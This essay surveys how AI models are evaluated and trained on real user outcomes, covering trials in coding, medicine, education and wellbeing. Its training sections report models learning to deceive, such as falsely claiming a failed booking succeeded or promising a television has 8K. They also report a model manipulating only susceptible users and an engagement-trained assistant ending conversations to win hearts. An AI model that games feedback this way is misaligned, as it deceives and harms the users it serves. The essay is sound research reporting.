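### Why usage logs mislead

A company with millions of logged conversations might prefer to compare its models without an experiment. The trouble is that users often choose the model themselves. In this invented example, developers give their hard tasks mostly to model A:

| | Hard tasks solved | Easy tasks solved | All tasks solved |
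|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 32 of 80 (40%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 50% |
| Model B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 70% |

Model A is 10 points better on both kinds of task but 20 points worse in the combined log. Logging more conversations wouldn't fix this. An analyst could compare the models on equally hard tasks if the log recorded difficulty, but it may not record how well a developer knows the code or how much a reader likes short summaries.

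Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how a small experiment can solve this problem. It assigns models to users at random and records the outcomes. From these, the analyst estimates $r^*(x,m)$, the average outcome when a user with prompt $x$ gets answer $m$. The analyst then replays stored prompts through each model $a$ to see what it would write, and averages the expected outcomes of those answers:

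$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(\cdot \mid x,a)}\left[r^*(x,m)\right]$$

Suppose 70% of users who get a short summary complete their task, compared with 50% of those who get a long one. If model A writes a short summary in 80% of replays of the prompt and model B does so in 30%, the expected success rates are 66% for A and 56% for B. This comparison is valid without the logs, though they can help the analyst estimate $r^*$ with less random error.

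The method assumes that a model affects the outcome only through its answer. This assumption fails if seeing the model's name changes how users judge or use the answer. The replayed prompt must include everything the model originally received, such as stored memories, and the experiment must have included answers similar to those being evaluated. The method also applies only to single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the user's replies depend on what the model wrote earlier, so replaying the old prompts doesn't show what would have happened.

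Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of combining the data, using summarising and coding tasks, and none was best in every case. They built the biased logs and small experiments from stored answers, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a company's real logs.

### Tests in users' own accounts

The system tested in a laboratory can also differ from the one people use at home. Benchmarks usually send each question to a model with no memory of earlier conversations, whereas a chatbot may draw on a user's history. To measure the difference, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy back the answers. They also gave the same prompts to the same models, now outdated, without any user history.

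Answers varied more in users' accounts than in tests without a user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a history, but 35% of the time in users' accounts. On one multiple-choice question about medicine, the models in users' accounts gave all four possible answers, including some that never appeared in the ordinary test. The researchers had picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so the variation on a typical question may be smaller. The chat products may also add their own instructions and tools, so personal history may not explain all of the difference.

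The study measured the answers, not their effects on users. But it shows that researchers who want to know a product's effects should let participants use it in their own accounts, even though the researchers then have less control over what each person sees.

### Simulated users

Replacing participants with language models would make these studies much cheaper. Wang and colleagues tried a simple simulation, giving the model either past conversations or a short profile of an invented user before each question. The profiles produced even more varied recommendations than real accounts did. On the medical question, they also produced all four answers, but favoured the correct one more than real accounts did. A simulation that looks realistic on one measure can therefore be wrong on another.

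In this crude simulation, the researchers ran 514 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, with ten simulated users. A model's score varied by about as much as the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard, a variation that ordinary tests missed. The researchers recommend adding simulated users to benchmarks and checking them against data from real accounts.

Those simulated users only supplied background for the model. To stand in for participants in a trial, they would also have to hold a conversation, misunderstand things, lose patience and act on advice. Kulveit and colleagues warn that current simulations probably understate people's biases, tiredness, emotions and diversity, and would use them for early screening but not as a substitute for real participants. Simulated users need to reproduce the effects found in real people, as well as sound like them.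 If one tutor raises real students' scores by five points more than another, simulated students should show a similar gap. A developer can check this by running some comparisons with both real and simulated students, but a language model playing a student offers no direct evidence of what a real student would remember a month later.

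## What have outcome studies found, and can they tell models apart?

Most outcome studies compare people who use an AI assistant with people who don't, as METR's trial of software developers did. Such a study can show whether the assistant helps. To replace a leaderboard, outcome studies would have to compare models with each other, and few do. Those that do have sometimes found a difference between a weak model and a strong one, but not between strong models.

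### Programmers with better and worse models

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with higher benchmark scores make programmers faster. The researchers gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding problems as they could, and checked the solutions with hidden tests. One group worked without AI, and everyone else had one of seven models, all now obsolete, which either answered questions in a chat window or suggested code as the person typed.

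People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. GPT-3.5 cut this by 78 seconds, Code Llama 34B by 64 and GPT-4o by 60, while Code Llama 7B added 10. Only the GPT-3.5 saving was statistically significant. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people finished.

A big lead on a benchmark did not always mean a big lead in speed. HumanEval, the benchmark in this comparison, consists of short programming problems:

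| Chat models compared | Lead on HumanEval | How much faster people were | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code Llama 34B over 7B | 19% | 22.8% | 2.8% to 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5 over Code Llama 34B | 85% | 8.3% | −11.2% to 24.6% |

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that, past a certain point, higher benchmark scores may stop making people faster. Their data fit this idea but don't establish it. The second interval runs from 11% slower to 25% faster, so GPT-3.5's true advantage over Code Llama 34B could be as large as the 22.8% measured in the first row. With only about 25 to 35 people per model, the study was too small to rank the better models. People using GPT-4o were not significantly faster than those using GPT-3.5 either, and the researchers added the GPT-4o group later, so participants were not randomly assigned to it.

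The study also compared programmers' performance with signs of which models they liked. They accepted 5% of autocomplete suggestions from Code Llama 34B, 9% from Code Llama 7B and 15% from GPT-3.5. The 34B model had the lowest acceptance rate, although people worked faster with it than with 7B. Participants complained that its suggestions ignored their earlier code or were in the wrong programming language. Its chat replies also took about twice as long as those of the other two models.

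Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences did not track performance. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the gap between 5% and 9% could be chance (p = 0.19), and GPT-3.5 came first on both acceptance and time saved. The mismatch is clearer between chat and autocomplete. People rated chat as significantly more helpful, but performed about equally well with both.

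Accepting a suggestion is also a hasty rating, since programmers often accept code just to see it formatted and then delete it. When the researchers checked whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later, code from GPT-3.5 and Code Llama 34B had remained more often than code from Code Llama 7B. This retention rate matched the differences in programmers' speed better than the acceptance rate did, and a developer could record it without asking users anything.

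*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) found a similar result outside programming. People answered questions with the help of a model that could look up relevant documents. The models had 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). People did clearly better with the largest model than with the smallest (p < 0.001), but the difference between the largest and the middle one could easily be due to chance (p = 0.354). With all three models, people working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

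### Medical advice

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a large medical study in which people using language models did worse than the models did alone. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, with options from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or a control group that could use any source they would normally turn to.

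| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Users often left out details the model needed, and models often mentioned a relevant condition that the user then left out of their final answer. The models' results on medical exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

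The trial compared models with each other, but it could detect only large differences. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 325 people. With one answer counted per person, groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 10 percentage points between two models.

Models are much easier to tell apart when experts grade their answers than when studies measure outcomes for users. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors graded four chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients and found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's. The margin of error on that 21.6-point gap is about nine points. But no patient had to act on the answers. If users forget or misread much of what they are told, the models' effects on health may differ less than their grades do.

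### Practice scores and exam scores

An assistant can improve the work a student hands in while reducing what the student learns. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested nearly a thousand high school pupils first with AI and then without it. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute maths sessions. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Both ran on GPT-4, and a control group used neither.

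During practice, pupils using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group. If the control group had averaged 30 out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor mostly avoided this loss, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against reading this as a gain in what pupils could do on their own.

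Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who had used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. A satisfaction survey at the end of practice might well have favoured GPT Base over no AI.

A later trial had the opposite result for an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool and had a GPT-4o account open, while the rest could use only traditional sources. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later.

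Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that gap could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068). They also got slightly better marks on their second essay, which they wrote without AI, but that result was similarly uncertain.

Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and when the researchers excluded everyone who admitted doing so, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so cheating can't explain the later gain.

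The two trials differed in the students' age, the subject and the task, any of which could explain the opposite results. How students use the time AI saves them may also matter. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time limit, and both groups used nearly all of it, but those with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Students doing homework can stop early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students, led by Strömberg, in which the harm to exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest.

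Based on the chat logs in Contractor and Reyes's trial, 61% of the AI users worked with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain things, 9% had it do the work for them, and most of the others did both. The students who had the AI do the work submitted much better essays than the control group at first, but had lost that advantage a week later. There were only about seven of these students, however, and they chose to use AI this way, so they may have been less interested in learning from the start.

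Experiments that steer students towards one kind of use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them, including Bastani's, encouraging students to work with the AI raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

Contractor and Reyes estimate that AI raised learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That average combines gains and losses. They also cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI did substantially worse on a later test without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI improved students' work in maths and reading, but left them less persistent and less successful when they no longer had it.

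None of this research shows that a better model teaches better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between those that used ChatGPT-4 and those that used ChatGPT-3.5. It suggests that classroom tasks may rarely need anything the older model couldn't do. But the studies also differed in their students, subjects and tests, which could hide a real advantage for the newer model. GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same underlying model but had different effects, so an education trial measures the whole product, including its instructions, and not the model alone.

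### Changes over days and weeks

Loneliness and dependence develop slowly, so studying them requires longer trials. In the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI described earlier, everyone used versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o. Participants' loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, according to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

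Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.3 minutes, which is light use compared with the users who raise the most concern. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined the trial with an automated analysis of over 3 million real conversations and a survey of 4,076 users. It found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and that the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence.

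An average over all users can easily miss harm to a small group. Suppose 1% of people become seriously dependent on one model and 2% on another. A trial would need about 2,300 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied whether giving a chatbot more information about its users changes how it affects them. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot either kept no information about them, received summaries of their earlier conversations, or received a profile based on a long survey. The final analysis included 992 participants.

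People felt closer to the chatbot over time, whichever version they had. Their closeness scores rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth. The average scores for the three versions were nearly identical, at 4.16 with no personal information, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the survey profile runs from about −0.20 to +0.32 points, so the profile probably mattered less than the passing of five days. People also rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over time, regardless of the version.

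Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because everyone used a chatbot on all five days. The changes could also have come from answering the same questionnaire five times, or from the daily change of topic, which went from what makes a healthy relationship to planning a difficult conversation. Random assignment supports comparisons between versions of the chatbot, but not between the first and last days.

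If people rate the same chatbot higher after a few days, for whatever reason, a developer who compares satisfaction ratings from an old model's regular users with those from a new model's first users will underrate the new model.

Some differences between the versions did appear. After the first session, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. Memory can't explain this, since the memory version had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suspect the cause was the different instructions given to the personalised versions. The number of personal details people shared also rose faster with the memory version than with no personalisation. People with the memory version didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate, so a survey alone would have missed this difference.

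By the end, people whose chatbot had no personal information, or had only memory, were less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those with the survey version didn't become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Ratings of the chatbot's answers wouldn't capture this effect, because it concerns how people deal with each other. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2025 study led by Luettgau, which reports that people readily followed personal advice from AI but that their wellbeing did not improve.

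### From writing code to software that people use

The benefit researchers find from an assistant also depends on which stage of the work they measure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI on software at several stages. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

In the best case, AI nearly tripled the amount of code developers wrote, but releases rose by less than a third and downloads may not have risen at all. The gap between code and releases could mean that people still need time to test and review what AI writes, or that much of the extra code isn't worth releasing. Downloads are the closest of the three to a measure of public benefit, but they would be a noisy way to compare two models because they also depend on marketing, competing products and how much new software people want.

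Results near the start of this chain arrive sooner and are easier to link to a particular model, so they are attractive for ranking models. But a model that ranks first on the amount of code written could rank lower on the number of working releases. Similarly, students who practiced with GPT Base did better than students without AI during practice, but worse in the exam.

### What these studies can rank

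| Study | What it compared | Did it separate the models? |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | Seven models and no AI | Code Llama 34B beat 7B, but the order of the better models is unclear |
| *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* | Three sizes of model | The largest beat the smallest, but not clearly the middle one |
| Bean and colleagues | Three models and people's usual sources | No model beat the usual sources |
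| Bastani and colleagues | Two chatbots using GPT-4, and no AI | Same model, but different effects on learning |
| Contractor and Reyes | Access to AI and no access | Not tested |
| *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* | Versions of ChatGPT using GPT-4o | Not tested |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Three versions of a chatbot | Not tested |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Stages of software production with AI | Not tested |

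These studies are most useful for deciding whether to use AI for a task and how to design the product around it. GPT Tutor's instructions measurably affected learning, and Cheng and colleagues could easily tell a flattering adviser from a critical one. The studies can also detect a large gap in ability between two models.

Outcome studies can't rank the leading models of 2026 because they tested older ones, such as GPT-4 from March 2023 and GPT-4o from May 2024. Even GPT-4o came out more than two years before GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may help people more, or they may fail in the same way if the problem is what users ask and remember. When researchers compared good models, the uncertainty was usually larger than the measured difference. Studies this small would probably have missed a modest difference, so the results don't prove that the models were equally useful.

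Differences between leading models may be even smaller. If access to AI raises learning by about 0.2 standard deviations, the better of two good models might add another 0.05. Detecting that difference would require about 6,300 students per model, roughly thirty times the total number in Contractor and Reyes's experiment.

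## Can models be trained on outcomes for users?

So far, models can be trained on outcomes for users only in part. Researchers have trained models on simulated consequences of their answers and on the messages users send next, and companies have trained them on emoji reactions and other signs of engagement. None of these experiments rewarded a model for a lasting benefit measured in real users, such as a better exam result.

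### Why outcomes are hard to train on

If a student asks a chatbot 200 questions during a term and then takes an exam, a developer who wants to train on the result has to work out which answers deserve credit for it. The exam gives a single score, months later, which also depends on the teacher and the student's other reading. If one better answer adds 0.1 points to the score, and scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial would need about 353,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

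Developers also rarely learn how a model's answers affected its users. A chatbot company doesn't receive its users' exam results, for example, and the users who come back to report how things went may not be typical. Even instant reactions are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI assistant left a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages.

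A developer may have replaced a model before the outcomes for its users are known. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One reward model, trained on data up to September 2024, predicted about 61% of annotators' choices in live chats from the September batch. It predicted only 50–51% in batches from the next three months, which is no better than guessing. Feedback on an older model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to improving the current model.

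The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) states that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes. Most attempts to train on outcomes use a substitute measure that is available sooner.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

One substitute for observing real outcomes is to simulate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation and tested it mainly on shopping advice. For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about three televisions. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer can't. If none has 8K and the chatbot promises that one does, the customer leaves happy and finds out only after buying it.

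A rating given before the purchase depends on the customer's forecast, and the chatbot can change that forecast without changing the television. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[U(s,a)\right] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\left[U(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s$ stands for the facts about the product, $w$ for the simulator's account of those facts, $b$ for the customer's beliefs after the conversation, $a$ for the customer's decision and $U$ for the benefit.

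Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. A customer who is 95% sure that the television has 8K expects a benefit of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If ratings follow expectations, the false promise gets a rating of 0.9 and the honest answer, which leads to no purchase, gets 0. Once the simulator reveals the real resolution, the false promise gets −1, which is lower than the honest answer's 0.

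Training takes four steps:

1. A simulated customer questions the chatbot, then buys one of the products or none.
2. The simulator reveals a consequence, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
3. The simulated customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices.

Liang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as both customer and simulator, and trained much smaller Llama models on 10,000 comparisons per task. They trained other copies on choices made without step 2 for comparison. They scored the real benefit as −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable option was available for $1,000 scored 0.8.

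| Training method | When the simulated customer gave feedback | Average rating (−1 to 1) | Real benefit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers gave the models trained on immediate feedback almost perfect ratings, but would on average have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight feedback made the average benefit positive, though still small. The pattern was the same when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

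Two hundred people then shopped with one of two trained models, using answers the models had written in advance. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
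| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The gap of 0.05 between the first ratings could easily be due to chance with groups of about 100. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the model that served people better. The participants shopped for imaginary products with requirements the researchers gave them, so the study can't show how people would rate a purchase they had owned for a month.

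### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator is tolerable because the chatbot's answer can't influence it. This is true for a television's resolution, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot wrote, so the simulator doesn't need to see the conversation. If the simulator gets the resolution wrong at random in 10% of cases, a false promise gets an average reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1, or −0.8. Honesty still scores higher, and would until the simulator was wrong more than half the time. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own small model, the benefit after reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

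Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the simulator treats every television from one brand as 8K, the chatbot gets the highest score whenever a customer buys that brand, and training pushes it to recommend the brand to everyone. This kind of over-optimisation can happen without the chatbot deceiving the simulator.

The simulator is also no longer independent when the conversation itself causes the outcome. To predict whether a student will remember a lesson, a simulator needs the lesson as input. A tutor could then be rewarded for explanations that the simulator treats as clear but that teach the student little. The same problem arises with emotional support, where the outcome depends on how the conversation affected the user.

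A simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on what an evaluator can miss by seeing only the first $N$ steps after a conversation. When they compare two outcomes, the error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step and $\gamma$ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 10. Ten steps of hindsight leave a possible error of 3.1, and 50 steps reduce it to 0.05. This guarantee assumes that the steps shown are true, so it doesn't cover a simulator's mistakes.

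The researchers had a table of correct features in all three settings, so they could have rewarded the chatbot directly for the real benefit to users. Simulation would be most useful for advice that has no such table, but its errors would also be hardest to detect there.

### What users write next

Some effects of a model's answer show up later in the same conversation. For example, a programmer runs the model's code and pastes in the error message, or a user points out that the answer ignored an instruction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trains models on these follow-up messages without asking anyone for a rating.

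In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model answers yes, but adds that water is wet, and the user complains. The method gives the same model the original question again, with the complaint attached as a hint, and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of its old answer. (A token is a word or part of one.) The training signal for token $i$ is

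$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the answer, $o$ is the follow-up message, $y_i$ is the token, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. If the complaint lowers the probability of continuing with "water" from 60% to 3%, the signal is ln 0.05, or about −3, and training makes that continuation less likely. If the complaint raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 80%, the signal is about +0.5.

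A thumbs down would count against the whole answer, including the correct "yes", whereas the user's follow-up shows which part was wrong and what the user wanted instead. When a user asks for a more formal version of an email, the method penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick". When the user asks an unrelated arithmetic question instead, the signal is close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

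Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations from a collection that other researchers had filtered for complaints, corrections and similar feedback. One model with 8 billion parameters improved its win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test that Heiner criticises, from 83.9% to 85.0%. With unfiltered conversations, the gains were smaller, and the score on a set of hard maths and coding prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. The answers improved modestly on these tests, but the researchers didn't measure whether users got more done.

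The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after only 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preference, the model soon adapted to the new one. A model that adapts this quickly could also learn to flatter someone who responds well to flattery. The researchers warn that follow-ups may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

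A follow-up also reflects only what the user has discovered when they write it, so the customer who believes the false promise about 8K may reply with thanks. The last answer in a conversation never gets a follow-up, although it may be the one the user acts on.

### Learning which users to manipulate

User ratings carry a further risk because the model has information about the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using small models that are now obsolete. They trained a safety-tuned Llama model over several rounds of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

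In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy-like conversations with only 2% of users rewarding it. The conversations contained hints about each user's character, and the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while giving the others sensible advice.

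Good feedback from 98% of users doesn't prevent a model from learning to manipulate the susceptible 2%, because training favors the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and susceptible users' prompts differ from other users' prompts. The harm is also hard to notice when so few users are susceptible. If manipulation raises approval among the 2% from 20% to 90%, overall approval rises by only 1.4 percentage points. In the experiment, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

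Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-like setting, even when it made up to 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped telling the lie and instead began, more subtly, to discourage users from travelling at all.

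No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. Their results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would in a real product. They also tried rewarding the model over as many as ten steps of a conversation, and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

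*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) extends the concern beyond therapy and bookings to models trained to win over simulated audiences in sales and on social media, and describes the result as emergent misalignment. It also notes that simulated customers may become more realistic if software agents take over some of the buying.

### Hearts and farewells

Meta's experiment with hearts did involve real users. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the assistant, each on at least a million live prompts:

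| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned this pattern and began ending conversations itself, sometimes repeating its goodbyes while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

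Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they seemed to reflect long-term satisfaction. People who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, and their odds were 8% higher for every ten percentage points. But enthusiastic people may be more likely both to give hearts and to return. Even if giving hearts did cause people to return, the 28% increase in hearts, from 0.100% to 0.128% of messages, would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues did not report whether more people came back.

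### Time spent and return visits

Meta made engagement the goal for its AI characters. Nie and colleagues measured breadth, which is how regularly people use the chatbot, and depth, which is how much they use it, counting only people who use it at all. Seven of the eight models that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025 improved engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

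Depth can rise without anyone using the chatbot more. If one person spends 10 minutes a week with it and another spends 50, the average is 30. If the first person stops using it, the average rises to 50. Breadth would fall in this case, which is a good reason to report both measures.

Time spent and return visits can both rise while users become worse off. A chatbot that takes 40 minutes to solve a problem scores higher on time than one that solves it in five. A tutor that does a student's homework may get a visit every evening, while one that teaches the method may get one a week. Someone may come back because yesterday's advice failed, or because talking to the chatbot has replaced talking to friends. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* cites a press account of a user whose late-night chat grew into days of continuous conversation. The chatbot reportedly reinforced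 a sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. One case can't show how common this is, but it would have scored well on both measures.

Return visits still carry some information that an instant rating lacks. A person who discovers that the television isn't 8K may stop using the chatbot that recommended it. Return visits are a crude form of hindsight feedback. They help detect failures that people notice and can blame on the chatbot, as long as those people have an alternative to switch to.

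Engagement signals can also cause problems during training, before the model reaches users. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or press thumbs up, but found the predictions unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs up only to the final answer and not to a clarifying question before it, so the prediction favoured long answers over useful questions. They also tended to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was saying something flattering. Meta used these predictions only to help select training examples, and relied mainly on trained annotators' choices between answers.

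A company with enough data can train for delayed rewards, at least in a recommender system. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, trained its recommendation system on users' behaviour later in a session and on whether they took up new interests. Engagement and retention improved in live tests, and Pinterest adopted the system. However, the later effects Pinterest chose to train on were still forms of engagement.

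### What developers say they optimise for

In August 2025, a few months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is "useful enough to come back to".

This is a statement of intent, and outsiders can't tell from it how much weight each goal carries in training or launch decisions. The two goals can conflict, as when a student finally understands the homework and no longer needs a tutor. OpenAI adds that people who get real help will want ChatGPT to do more for them and may subscribe, so the company has a commercial reason to make it useful. That reason is strongest where users can tell they have been helped.

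Meta's papers contain more evidence about a narrower goal, engagement. Nie and colleagues state that they optimised for it, and they report live tests. They describe the product as a place for entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but they evaluated the models on engagement, safety and how well the characters followed instructions, and reported no measure of wellbeing. Meta reported the engagement gains itself, from tests on its own users that each lasted only a week.

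OpenAI could test its first goal by running a randomised trial in ChatGPT and asking users a week later whether they had finished what they came to do.

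## Who decides which effects are good?

A trial like that would count a conversation as a success if the user finished what they came to do. This criterion seems reasonable, but somebody had to choose it, and a different choice could change which model wins. Outcome evaluation shifts the judgement of what is good from the people rating answers to whoever picks the outcome.

Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her partner, Tom, because he missed her birthday dinner. She asks a chatbot for a message that will make him apologise, and it writes a cold one that threatens to end the relationship. Ruth is pleased, presses thumbs up and sends it. Tom apologises, but the next morning Ruth rereads the message and wishes she hadn't sent it. Some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study similarly regretted messages that didn't sound like them.

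Another chatbot might first have asked Ruth what she wanted to happen between her and Tom. A randomised trial of the two chatbots, with many people in Ruth's position, could produce these invented results:

| Outcome | Writes the message at once | Asks a question first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pleased with the answer | 85% | 70% |
| Got the apology they wanted | 60% | 50% |
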